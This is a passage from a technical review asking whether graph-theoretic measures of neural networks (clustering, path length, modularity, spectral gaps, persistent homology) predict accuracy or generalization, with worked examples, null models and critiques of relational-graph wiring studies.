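# Do graph-theoretic properties of trained neural networks predict generalization or capability?

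## How is a neural network turned into a graph, and what can be measured on it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units and the adjustable connections between them. A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. Textbooks have long drawn neural networks as graphs, with dots for the units and lines for the connections. Graph theory provides measures of how tightly nodes cluster, how many steps separate them, and how cleanly they fall into groups. Researchers have computed these measures on trained networks and asked whether they predict how well the networks perform, especially on data not used in training.

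The same network can be turned into a graph in more than one way, though, and a measure can be high on one graph and exactly zero on another. Most disagreements in this field are hard to follow without knowing which graph each study used.

### Networks, training and the generalization gap

The basic unit, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$. Neuron $i$ with inputs $x_j$ computes

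$$x_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

and the result is its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and in a plain feedforward network each layer feeds only the next. Shine, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear reconfiguration of network edges, topology and information content*, studied a small network of this kind that recognizes handwritten digits. It has 784 input neurons (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and 10 output neurons, one per digit. That makes 994 neurons and 89,400 weights.

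A convolutional network, the classic design for images, slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel. Graph studies usually treat each channel as a single unit because its neurons all share the same weights. A transformer, the design behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and contains many attention heads. For every token, a head computes a set of attention weights over that token and the earlier ones. These weights add up to one and determine how much information flows from each position. The model computes new attention weights for every text, whereas the learned weights $w_{ij}$ stay fixed after training.

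Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of training examples. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples held back from training. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) defines the generalization gap of a classifier as its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. A network with 99% accuracy on the training set and 91% on the test set therefore has a gap of 8 percentage points. A small gap is a good sign only if training accuracy is high, because a network that guesses at random on both sets also has a gap of about zero.

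Correlation coefficients and R-squared come up often. A correlation coefficient measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line, with 0 meaning no linear relation. R-squared measures the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For a straight-line fit with one predictor, R-squared is the correlation squared, so a correlation of 0.5 means the predictor accounts for a quarter of the variation. Neither statistic shows whether one quantity causes the other.

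### Four ways to draw the graph

A **weight graph** is the most direct way to represent a network as a graph, and it needs only the trained weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat each neuron as a node and connect two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them is nonzero. The edge's weight is the absolute value of that network weight. The graph omits the direction of connections, the signs of the weights, and the biases. For convolutional networks, they use channels as nodes, and the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute values in the filter slice that connects them.

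Other researchers keep more detail in the graph. Shine and colleagues keep the direction and sign of each connection. *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the sign and includes the biases. The sign matters because a neuron with incoming weights of +2 and −2 and no bias has a total incoming strength of 0 in a signed graph and 4 in an unsigned one, so it can look idle in one study and important in another.

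*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) represents a network as a **relational graph**. The paper argues that the usual graph is too constrained to analyze well with graph theory, because its edges all point forward, it has no cycles, and it is divided into layers. The relational graph instead uses the same nodes for every layer. Each node stands for a group of channels, both as input to a layer and as output from it, and an edge means that two groups exchange information. One layer of computation is one round of exchange over the graph, and a deep network repeats the exchange for many rounds.

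An ordinary fully connected layer corresponds to the complete graph, in which every node has an edge to every other. Deleting an edge removes the corresponding block of weights from every layer. Layers can differ in width. With four nodes, a layer of width 5 splits into groups of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and a layer of width 9 into groups of 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each node needs at least one unit in every layer, so the graph can't have more nodes than the narrowest layer has units. The designer picks the relational graph before training, so it requires no trained weights or data.

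In a **functional graph**, the edges come from the neurons' behaviour, so building one requires running the network on inputs. Ballester and colleagues record every neuron's activation on each training example, compute the correlation between each pair of neurons, and define the distance between them as one minus the absolute value of their correlation. They exclude neurons with constant activation because their correlations are undefined.

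Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, correlate the activations of neurons in one layer of a language model across the tokens of a single text. Each text yields its own graph, about 10,000 per model. Because these graphs vary from text to text, they can only help predict which texts a given model handles well, whereas Ballester and colleagues get one graph per network and can compare networks with each other.

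Nodes can also be attention heads instead of neurons, as in *Looking Inside LLMs* by Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026). For each head, they average the query vectors, which the head uses to compute its attention weights, over the tokens of an answer, and repeat this for many questions. Plain correlation compares lists of single numbers, but each head now has a list of vectors. They therefore use a related method, canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of vector entries that correlate most strongly between two heads.

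In an **attention graph**, the nodes are the tokens of one input and the edges are attention weights. Building one requires running the model on data, and each input gives a new graph for every head in every layer. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) keeps each head's graph separate and directed. *Geometry of Reason* (2026) and *Spectral Archaeology* (2026) make each graph undirected by averaging each weight with its counterpart in the opposite direction, then merge all the heads of a layer into one graph.

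All four ways of drawing the graph also rely on single neurons, channels, heads or tokens being the right nodes. This assumption is harder to defend when we consider causes, as discussed later.

### The measures, on two joined triangles

An example graph has six nodes, A to F. Edges join A, B and C to one another, and D, E and F to one another. A single edge, from C to D, connects these two groups.

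The graph's adjacency matrix is a six-by-six grid with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. In a weighted graph, the edge weights replace the 1s. Six nodes form 15 possible pairs, and 7 of these share an edge, so the graph's density is 7/15, or 0.47. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, which is 3 for C and D and 2 for the rest. In a weighted graph, the sum of a node's edge weights is used instead and is called its strength or weighted degree. A node with a much higher degree than most is a hub. Hubs that connect to one another form a rich club, which is measured by the rich-club coefficient.

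A node's clustering coefficient is the share of its neighbour pairs that are joined by an edge. A's two neighbours, B and C, are joined, so A scores 1, as do B, E and F. C has three neighbours (A, B and D), which form three pairs, but only A and B are joined, so C scores 1/3, as does D. The average over the six nodes is 0.78.

Average path length is the mean number of steps on the shortest route between two nodes. Seven pairs are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four (such as A and E) are three, so the mean is 27/15 = 1.8. It has an awkward property: if the graph falls into separate pieces, some pairs have no route at all and the mean becomes infinite. Global efficiency avoids this by averaging the inverse of the distance,

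$$E = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes and $d_{ij}$ the distance between nodes $i$ and $j$. A pair with no route contributes zero. For the two triangles $E$ is 0.69, and for a complete graph it is 1.

Two measures score a division into groups. Modularity, the $Q$ of the physicist Mark Newman, compares the share of edges inside groups with the share one would expect if the same nodes, with the same degrees, had found their partners at random:

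$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{e_c}{m} - \left( \frac{d_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $m$ is the total number of edges, $e_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the sum of that group's degrees. Each triangle contains 3 of the 7 edges and half of the total degree, so it contributes 3/7 − 1/4, and the two together give $Q$ = 0.357. Putting all six nodes into one group gives exactly 0. The weighted version replaces counts with sums of weights, as *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) does for a graph of attention heads. In a layered weight graph, the comparison is slightly inaccurate because the formula assumes some edges between neurons of the same layer, where the architecture allows none.

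The normalized cut, or n-cut, divides the edge weight leaving each group by the group's total degree and adds up the results. One edge leaves each triangle and each has a total degree of 7, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.286. Low values mean clear groups, the reverse of $Q$. The maximum under this formula equals the number of groups, so an n-cut of 1 would be poor for two groups and excellent for twelve. Filan and colleagues use this formula. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) multiplies it by one half, which would make the n-cut for the two triangles 0.143.

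Both scores are calculated for a particular split of the graph, so researchers must first find a good split. Finding the one with the lowest n-cut exactly is infeasible for large graphs, so they use approximate methods, which can give misleading results. Filan and colleagues occasionally got n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons were almost disconnected from the rest. They retrained those networks, judging that the score did not describe most of the graph.

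The approximate method they use rests on the graph Laplacian, the matrix $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvalue of $L$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some nonzero vector $v$ satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$. The full set of eigenvalues is the spectrum. For an undirected graph the smallest is always 0, and the number of zeros equals the number of separate pieces. The distance from 0 to the second-smallest eigenvalue is the spectral gap. (Some authors use that name for the distance between the two largest eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix.)

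The gap is 0.44 for the two triangles. Cutting the bridge would lower it to 0, and adding every missing edge would raise it to 6. The corresponding vector is positive on A, B and C and negative on D, E and F, so its signs identify the two groups. Spectral clustering extends this method to more groups, usually with a version of the Laplacian that divides by each node's degree.

Two papers that use the Laplacian of an attention graph measure different things. *Spectral Archaeology* treats the graph as undirected and computes the Laplacian's second-smallest eigenvalue, which is high when the tokens are well connected and low when they split into fragments. Binkowski and colleagues keep the direction of attention. Tokens in these models can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the Laplacian has only zeros above the diagonal and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. Each one is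 the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives to itself. These eigenvalues may be useful, but they contain no information about whether the graph is connected.

Persistent homology records structure at every edge strength. Suppose the edges within each triangle have strengths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the bridge has 0.3. The method starts with six isolated nodes and adds edges from strongest to weakest. At 0.9 the six components become four, at 0.8 they become two, and those two remain separate until the bridge merges them at 0.3. The wide gap between 0.8 and 0.3 reflects the two groups. The method also tracks loops, recording the strength at which each appears and the strength at which it is filled in. In the most common construction, according to *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a triangle is filled in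 as soon as all three of its edges are present, so it never counts as a loop. A ring of four nodes counts as a loop until an edge joins two opposite nodes. The output is a list of the strengths at which each component or loop appears (its birth) and disappears (its death), which researchers reduce to summaries such as the average lifetime. The amount of computation usually grows faster than the cube of the number of neurons, so for large networks Ballester and colleagues (2022) work with samples of neurons.

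### Missing triangles, thresholds and size

A plain feedforward weight graph contains no triangles at all. A triangle needs three neurons with an edge between every two of them, but edges run only between adjacent layers. If A is in layer 1 and B in layer 2, a third neuron joined to B must be in layer 1 or layer 3, and neither position allows an edge to A. The ordinary clustering coefficient is therefore zero, before training and after it, for a brilliant network and a useless one. Any study that reports clustering in such a network has either changed the definition or used another graph. In a relational or functional graph triangles are free to form. (Networks with connections that skip a layer can have them in the weight graph too.)

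Unweighted measures also cannot distinguish between networks with the same architecture, because training leaves nearly all weights nonzero and an unweighted graph records only whether an edge exists. Shine and colleagues' digit network has 89,400 edges out of 493,521 possible pairs, a density of 0.18, whatever it has learned. These measures are even less informative on functional graphs, where almost every pair of neurons has some correlation and the density is close to 1.

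One option is to keep the weights and use measures that can handle them, such as the n-cut and the weighted $Q$. Another is to discard edges weaker than a chosen threshold, but the choice of threshold can greatly change the result even when the underlying system stays the same. For the two triangles, with the strengths given above, a threshold of 0.2 keeps every edge and gives a clustering of 0.78. A threshold of 0.5 removes the bridge, which raises clustering to 1. A threshold of 0.75 also removes the weakest side of each triangle, and clustering drops to 0.

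Researchers often fix the density instead and keep, for instance, the strongest 10% of pairs, so that all graphs have the same proportion of their possible edges. Huang and colleagues do this. In *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory*, van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer (2010) objected that, for brain scans, this can add meaningless edges to a weakly connected graph and remove real ones from a strongly connected graph. Brain researchers sometimes compute a measure over a range of thresholds and report the area under the curve, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. A study should at least show how its result changes with the threshold. Zheng and colleagues did, and found that removing up to 90% of the edges barely hurt their predictions. With 1% of the edges left, R-squared was still above 0.6, compared with around 0.9 for the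 full graphs.

Van Wijk and colleagues warn that most graph measures depend on the number of nodes and the average degree, in ways that vary with the kind of graph, so directly comparing two networks of different sizes can produce a spurious difference. This matters a great deal when comparing a small language model with a large one. Attention graphs have a similar problem with text length. The attention each token gives out sums to one, so the total edge weight equals the number of tokens and grows with the length of the text. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) criticizes features built on the attention Laplacian for this length dependence. Binkowski and colleagues try to remove it by dividing the attention each token receives by the number of tokens that could have attended to it.

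### Null models

Researchers can't tell whether a clustering coefficient of 0.78 is high from the number alone, because a graph with many edges will contain many triangles by chance. They therefore compare the graph with a null model, a randomized version that keeps some chosen features and scrambles everything else. They generate many such versions and check where the real graph's score falls among theirs.

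The usual recipe for unweighted graphs is degree-preserving rewiring. Pick two edges, swap their end points, and repeat. In the example, replace A–B and E–F with A–E and B–F. Every node keeps its degree, yet both triangles are gone:

| Measure | Two joined triangles | After one swap |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.78 | 0 |
| Average path length | 1.80 | 1.67 |
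| Global efficiency | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| $Q$, split ABC / DEF | 0.357 | 0.071 |
| n-cut, same split | 0.286 | 0.857 |
| Spectral gap | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The example is small enough to do this exhaustively. Exactly 54 graphs on six labelled nodes have these degrees, and they average 0.21 for clustering and 1.62 for path length. The example's clustering of 0.78 is well above that baseline, but it is weak evidence of anything, because 6 of the 54 graphs are also pairs of joined triangles, and one random draw in nine would therefore match the original exactly.

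The small-world index has a null model built in. Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, define it as

$$S = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

with $C$ for clustering, $L$ for average path length, and the subscript for random graphs. A value above 1 counts as small-world: more clustered than chance, without correspondingly longer paths. Humphries and Gurney take random graphs with the same number of nodes and edges. Huang and colleagues take degree-preserving ones, and they multiply by the ratio of global efficiencies where the original divides by the ratio of path lengths.

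Clustering is also commonly defined as three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, which gives 0.6 for the example instead of 0.78. With the degree-preserving baseline, the same six-node graph has an index of 2.7, 3.3 or 3.6, depending on these choices. The spread can be much larger in real data. For a map of the internet, Humphries and Gurney got an index of 98 with one definition of clustering and 1,093 with the other. A freshwater food web counted as small-world under one definition (1.7) but not under the other (0.74).

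They also found that the index grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes across 27 real networks, and that it falls towards 1 as density rises. Dividing by a random baseline therefore does not make graphs of different sizes comparable.

For weight graphs, Filan and colleagues shuffle the weights within each layer 50 times and measure how many standard deviations the real network's n-cut lies from the shuffled average. The shuffle keeps each layer's collection of weights, so any difference must come from their arrangement rather than from sparsity or a few very large values. But it does not preserve the total weight of each neuron's connections. If training produces some neurons whose weights are generally large, the shuffle scatters those weights, and a real network could differ from its shuffled copies for that reason alone, even without distinct groups of neurons.

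Clustering in functional graphs needs even more careful interpretation, because strong correlations tend to form triangles. If neuron A has a correlation of 0.9 with B, and B has a correlation of 0.9 with C, then the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.62. Rewiring does not preserve this constraint, so a correlation graph will tend to look more clustered than its rewired copies even if the underlying system has no interesting organization. The exact bound does not apply to the similarity score of Huang and colleagues, but the tendency probably does. For functional graphs, comparing models, or comparing a model with itself before training, is more informative than finding an index above 1.

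### Where the measures come from

These tools all came from other fields. Graph theory goes back to Leonhard Euler's 1736 solution to a puzzle about the bridges of Königsberg. In 1998, Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the idea of small-world networks, which are as clustered as a regular lattice but have short paths like a random graph. Neuroscientists soon applied the idea to the brain, using brain regions as nodes and either nerve tracts or correlated activity as edges. The procedure for building the functional graph of an artificial neural network is copied directly from theirs.

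An early study of 19 people found shorter paths in the brain networks of those with higher IQ scores. *Brain Anatomical Network and Intelligence* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2009) studied 79 adults and found that the more intelligent group had higher global efficiency in their nerve-tract networks. Huang and colleagues cite such studies as the reason to look for small-world structure in language models.

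The link has not held up well for networks of correlated activity, the kind that the language-model work imitates. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) analysed four independent data sets covering more than 2,000 people. General intelligence was not significantly associated with global efficiency in any of them, nor with a small-world score designed to be less sensitive to density. Clustering was positively associated with intelligence in two of the four.

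## Does the wiring pattern chosen before training affect accuracy?

Relational graphs let researchers test directly whether wiring affects accuracy, because they can choose a graph, build a network from it, train the network and measure its accuracy. In 2020, You and colleagues did this with thousands of graphs and found that some sparse wiring patterns beat full wiring when the networks used the same amount of computation. The gains were small, and part of them may come from the sparse networks having wider layers, which they can have without using more computation.

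### Thousands of graphs at one computing cost

In round $r$ of the exchange, which is one layer of the network, node $i$ combines its neighbours' values much as a neuron combines its inputs:

$$x_i^{(r+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i)} W_{ij}^{(r)}\, x_j^{(r)}\Big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of values in node $i$'s group of channels, $W_{ij}$ is the block of weights from group $j$ to group $i$, and $N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours. Every round uses the same graph but has its own weights. The first layer, which takes in the pixels, and the last layer, which produces the answers, stay fully connected.

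Jiaxuan You and colleagues described each graph by its clustering coefficient and average path length. Standard methods for generating random graphs cover only a small part of the possible combinations, so they designed a more flexible one, WS-flex, based on the Watts–Strogatz model. That model places the nodes on a ring, joins each to its nearest neighbours, and then moves one end of each edge to a random node with probability $p$. The graph has high clustering and long paths when $p = 0$, and is close to random when $p$ is near 1.

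WS-flex drops the requirement that all nodes start with the same degree, so the average degree can take any value. A graph of 64 nodes with an average degree of 9 has 288 edges. Each node first adds 4 edges to its nearest neighbours, for a total of 256, and then 32 randomly chosen nodes add one more each. The rewiring step is unchanged.

They generated 2.7 million graphs of 64 nodes, sorted them into a fine grid by clustering and path length, and kept one graph from each occupied cell, which left 3,942. They turned each into a five-layer feedforward network and trained it five times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The fully connected version had 512 units per hidden layer. Sparser networks have fewer weights and need less computation at the same width, so they widened the layers of these networks until the number of multiplications and additions matched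 that of the fully connected network to within 0.5%.

| Relational graph | Path length | Clustering | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34% |
| Cat cortex | 1.81 | 0.55 | 33.01% |
| Macaque whole cortex | 2.38 | 0.46 | 32.77% |
| Good region shared by all architectures | 1.82–2.28 | 0.43–0.50 | 32.50% |
| Best single graph | 2.48 | 0.45 | 32.05% |

The best graph had an error 1.3 percentage points below that of the complete graph. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the lowest of 3,942 noisy averages is partly the result of luck. The average error across the good region is a more reliable measure, and it was 0.8 points below that of the complete graph. Brain wiring also did slightly better than the complete graph, but the 0.3-point advantage of the cat's wiring is no larger than the spread reported for the complete graph.

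To find which graphs performed best, they sorted the graphs into 52 coarse bins and kept the bins that were not significantly worse than the best one. For the five-layer network, these bins covered clustering from 0.10 to 0.50 and path lengths from 1.82 to 2.75. Error was lowest at intermediate values of both measures and rose on either side.

They then trained larger convolutional networks on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network takes about a day to train on eight graphics processors, so they tested only about 50 graphs per architecture. Networks wired with the best graphs were 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than those wired with the complete graph.

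Graphs that worked well in the small network also tended to work well in ResNet-34, a much deeper convolutional network. The correlation across the 52 bins was 0.658, so the small network's results accounted for about 43% of the variation in the large one's. The ranking of graphs also appeared early in training, with a correlation of 0.93 between ResNet-34's errors after three passes through the training data and its errors after 100. A designer could therefore discard poor graphs after training each network briefly, but this does not show that the graph measures alone are enough to identify them.

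### Sparser graphs buy wider layers

Matching the networks on computation removes that confounder but introduces width as another, because the sparse networks that beat the complete graph also had wider hidden layers. For a graph with eight neighbours per node, the stated budget of 2.89 million operations allows hidden layers of roughly 800 units instead of 512.

Clustering and path length are also closely tied to density. Two joined nodes are one step apart and any other pair is at least two steps apart, so the average path length $L$ and the density $\rho$ satisfy

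$$L \geq 2 - \rho$$

with equality when no pair is more than two steps apart. Random graphs of 64 nodes satisfy the equality almost exactly once they have more than about 30% of the possible edges. Over that range, a plot of error against path length is a plot of error against density with the axis reversed. The clustering coefficient of a random graph is also, on average, equal to its density. Moving from the complete graph to the good region thus means removing most of the edges, whatever else changes.

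You et al. also plotted error against other measures in their appendix, including average degree, and several of these plots show the same U-shape. They did not compare graphs of equal degree. For the five-layer network, the lower edge of the good region is a clustering of about 0.10, roughly what a random graph has at the lowest densities they used, so some sparse random graphs were not significantly worse than the best clustered ones. The region shared by all the architectures is narrower and requires clustering above the random level, but it is so small that it can contain only a few of the graphs trained on ImageNet.

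Width alone can produce gains of this size. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) widened networks and deleted randomly chosen weights before training to keep the total number of weights fixed. They did not control clustering or path length. On ImageNet, widening every layer of a ResNet-18 in proportion, from 64 to 181 channels in the first layer, raised accuracy from 68.03% to 70.66%, with 11.7 million weights in both cases. The same wider network with no weights deleted had 90.7 million weights and reached 70.91%.

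Their gain of 2.6 points is larger than any of the ImageNet gains from relational graphs. The networks and training methods differ, so this doesn't prove that width explains the earlier result. But the two effects also weaken under similar conditions. Golubeva and colleagues found the largest benefits on difficult tasks and in small models that could not fit all their training data. Jiaxuan You and colleagues found that the complete graph beat most sparse graphs when an eight-layer convolutional network with 64 channels learned CIFAR-10, an easy task for it. When they reduced the network to 16 channels, sparse graphs again beat the complete graph.

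In their appendix, the ranking of the graphs reversed completely in a three-layer network, which is harder to explain by width. Such a network has only one round of exchange over the relational graph, and they suggest that information needs more rounds to spread between sparsely connected groups. If so, the effect of path length depends on the number of layers, and no single range of values can be right for every depth. In an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10, they found no good region.

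### Changing the wiring without changing the width

In some designs, the number of edges has almost no effect on the amount of computation. In *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019) made each node a whole convolution and each edge a path for data. A node adds up its inputs before processing them, so an extra edge requires only one extra weight. The amount of computation varied by about 2% between networks, and the number of channels did not depend on the wiring.

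"Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition" compares networks wired as 32-node graphs from three standard recipes, with five networks trained on ImageNet for each setting. The best setting, a heavily rewired Watts–Strogatz graph, averaged 73.8% accuracy. The worst averaged 70.7% and came from the Barabási–Albert recipe, in which new nodes prefer to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The standard deviation among networks from the same setting was usually only 0.2 to 0.4 points, far smaller than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst settings.

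The worst setting, however, gave each new node a single edge, producing a tree with 31 edges, the minimum that can connect 32 nodes. The best setting had at least twice as many. Watts–Strogatz graphs allow a better-controlled comparison because they have the same number of edges with and without rewiring. The unrewired ring was less accurate in every case. Wiring therefore matters here even at equal density, although rewiring also changes the network's depth by breaking up the long chain of operations around the ring.

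Randomly wired networks also beat standard designs, reaching 79.0% accuracy against 77.1% for ResNet-50 with nearly the same amount of computation. But they had 31.9 million weights to ResNet-50's 25.6 million, so this comparison is weaker evidence about wiring than the one between graph recipes.

A larger survey found no single graph feature that could isolate the best networks. Janik and Nowak (2020), in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*, trained 1,020 networks of a similar kind on CIFAR-10, each with about 853,000 weights, and calculated 54 features of their graphs. Several features could pick out the worst networks, which had sparse connections and long chains of operations. A random forest, a statistical model that combines many features, did identify a group of good networks, so the graphs contained some information about accuracy.

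Janik and Nowak then defined a new criterion for graphs that are elongated overall but have no single edge whose removal would split them. Of the top 50 networks, 68% met it, compared with 17% of the rest. They chose the cut-off partly by looking at these same results, so the criterion still needs a test on new networks.

Janik and Nowak's results also conflict with those of Xie and colleagues on which method of generating graphs is best. Watts–Strogatz graphs made up 70% of Janik and Nowak's bottom 50 networks and only 12% of their top 50. Some Watts–Strogatz networks did well while others with the same settings, differing only in the random draw, did badly. Unlike Xie and colleagues, Janik and Nowak used one graph for the whole network and added a shortcut inside every node, so a method that works in one design can evidently fail in another.

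In *Graph-based Neural Architecture Search with Operation Embeddings*, Chatzianastasis, Dasoulas and colleagues (2021) call clustering and path length strong indicators of performance, because the best architectures from their automated search had similar values for both. Their graphs have only eight nodes, each a whole layer, an input or an output, so neither measure can vary much independently.

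In *Beyond multilayer perceptrons*, Boccato, Ferrante and colleagues (2024) compared networks whose individual neurons were connected as random, small-world or hub-dominated graphs with an ordinary network that had one hidden layer. Every network had 128 neurons and 732 connections, and they tuned the training settings separately for each type. The task was to classify points on a curved surface in three dimensions. On the hardest versions, the irregular graphs were significantly more accurate than the ordinary network.

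The irregular networks did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, and none of 27 graph measures accounted for accuracy. They were all deep, in that information could pass through many neurons in sequence, while the ordinary network had a single hidden layer. Boccato and colleagues give a related explanation, that the irregular networks can build a complicated function out of simpler ones. Comparing them with an ordinary network of several layers would help to show whether irregular wiring adds anything beyond depth.

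Tomczak (2026), in *Heterogeneous Connectivity in Sparse Networks*, held width, depth and the number of weights fixed and varied how connections were distributed among neurons, from an equal number of inputs for every neuron to far more for a few. Across four datasets and sparsity levels from 80% to 99.9%, the distribution made no significant difference to accuracy. With 90% of the weights removed, every version's accuracy was within 0.2 to 0.6 points of the fully connected network's.

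Uneven wiring helped slightly when training could change the wiring. Tomczak used a training method that repeatedly removes weak connections and adds promising new ones, and found that it produced much the same uneven distribution of connections across neurons regardless of the starting point. Starting from that distribution raised accuracy by 0.16 to 0.49 points on three datasets, compared with the method's standard starting point. Which neurons received the extra connections apparently mattered more than how uneven the distribution was. These experiments did not vary clustering or path length, so they rule out only one way fixed wiring might matter.

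### Communities and depth

Arya and Lee (2025), in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, which they revised in September 2026, returned to relational graphs and added a property that WS-flex does not control: division into communities. They used graphs of 128 nodes in up to eight equal groups and varied the mixing parameter $\mu$, the share of a node's edges that lead outside its own group. For $c$ equal groups, Newman's modularity is approximately

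$$Q \approx 1 - \mu - \frac{1}{c}$$

Changing $\mu$ moves edges between groups without changing their expected number, so the comparison holds density fixed.

The paper reports that in five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, random graphs with communities improved on the complete graph by 2.8% on average and 5.3% at best. It does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or shares of the complete graph's 33.28% error. The best error would be about 28.0% in the first case and about 31.5% in the second.

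Arya and Lee's data mostly contradict their conclusion that communities help learning. Error fell steadily as $\mu$ rose from 0 to 1, so networks did better as their groups became less separate. With eight groups, the rank correlation between $\mu$ and error was −0.91 for random graphs and −0.87 for graphs with hubs. The lowest errors occurred where $Q$ was near zero or negative, meaning that the best graphs had about as many edges inside groups as chance would produce, or fewer. The trend is good evidence that the arrangement of edges affects accuracy at equal density.

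The comparison with the complete graph is less clear. Arya and Lee describe their networks as having a fixed width and do not mention matching the amount of computation. If the width was the same, the sparse networks outperformed the complete graph with fewer weights, and extra width cannot explain the difference. Sparsity itself could, since a network with fewer weights has less capacity to memorize its training data.

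Boccato and colleagues also tested whether community structure affects accuracy and found no significant effect. They compared graphs that had dense groups with few links between them to graphs that had most of their links between groups, using four or eight groups in each case. Their task was much simpler and they trained only five networks per setting, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

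When Arya and Lee increased the depth to eight layers, every graph with communities that they tested did worse than the complete graph, which they call a reversal of the five-layer result. But the complete graph's error is 33.28% in both comparisons, which suggests that they compared eight-layer sparse networks with a five-layer dense one. If so, the result shows that the deeper sparse networks trained poorly, and a dense eight-layer network might have done just as badly.

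Arya and Lee also present the result as reproducing a failure that You and colleagues had reported at eight layers. That failure occurred in a convolutional network and disappeared in a narrower network of the same depth. For plain feedforward networks like Arya and Lee's, You and colleagues found that the ranking of graphs at seven layers closely matched the ranking at five.

### Transformers

*Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks* (Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test on transformers. Each layer starts out sparse, with units connected mainly to units at nearby positions in the next layer. During training, the method removes weak connections and adds new ones between units that are already linked by many short paths, so it uses only the graph to choose where to add connections.

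The experiments used language models with 60 million, 130 million and 1 billion weights, based on Meta's LLaMA design. With 70% of its connections removed, the largest model had a slightly better perplexity than the fully connected version, at 14.53 against 14.62. The two smaller sparse models did worse than their fully connected counterparts, at 28.12 against 26.56 for 60 million weights and 20.10 against 19.27 for 130 million. At the largest size, an older method that adds new connections at random had a worse perplexity of 16.37.

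The gap between 14.53 and 16.37 suggests that which connections a transformer has can affect its performance, even at equal density. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting pattern, because the two methods also remove and add connections by different rules, and the wiring changes throughout training. Zhang and colleagues do not test whether clustering or path length predicts perplexity among models with the same number of connections.

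### What happens to a fully connected network

In all these experiments, a designer or a rewiring rule imposed the wiring. Most networks in use start fully connected within each layer, and their relational graph is complete before and after training. Any graph structure that predicts their performance would have to emerge in the weights.

Jiaxuan You and colleagues looked for such structure in one side experiment. They trained a fully connected five-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, divided the units of every hidden layer into 64 groups, and combined the weights between each pair of groups across all hidden layers and in both directions. They linked only the pairs whose combined weight exceeded a threshold. The resulting graphs looked random before training and moved towards the good region during training, but did not reach it.

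This experiment links designed wiring to learned structure. If ordinary training moves a network's weights towards a pattern that also works well when a designer imposes it, measuring the trained weights might indicate how well training has gone. But You and colleagues did not test whether networks whose weights moved further towards that pattern were more accurate.

The grouping is also partly arbitrary. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer in a fully connected network, together with their weights, does not change the network's outputs, but it puts different neurons into each group and so can change the extracted graph. A weight graph avoids this problem because each neuron in each layer is a separate node. The observed movement could also come from a few neurons with unusually large weights. Groups containing them would keep more edges after thresholding, and such uneven degrees tend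 to raise clustering even when the edges are otherwise random.

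## Do trained weights form modules, and do more modular networks generalize better?

In a network that starts fully connected, modules can only form if training makes the weights inside some groups of neurons larger than the weights between groups. Papers on this subject often conflate whether training produces such modules with whether networks with clearer modules perform better. Image classifiers often develop weak modules. Few studies address performance, and most of their evidence shows no general benefit, although modules can help when the task consists of independent parts.

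### Testing a network against its own shuffled weights

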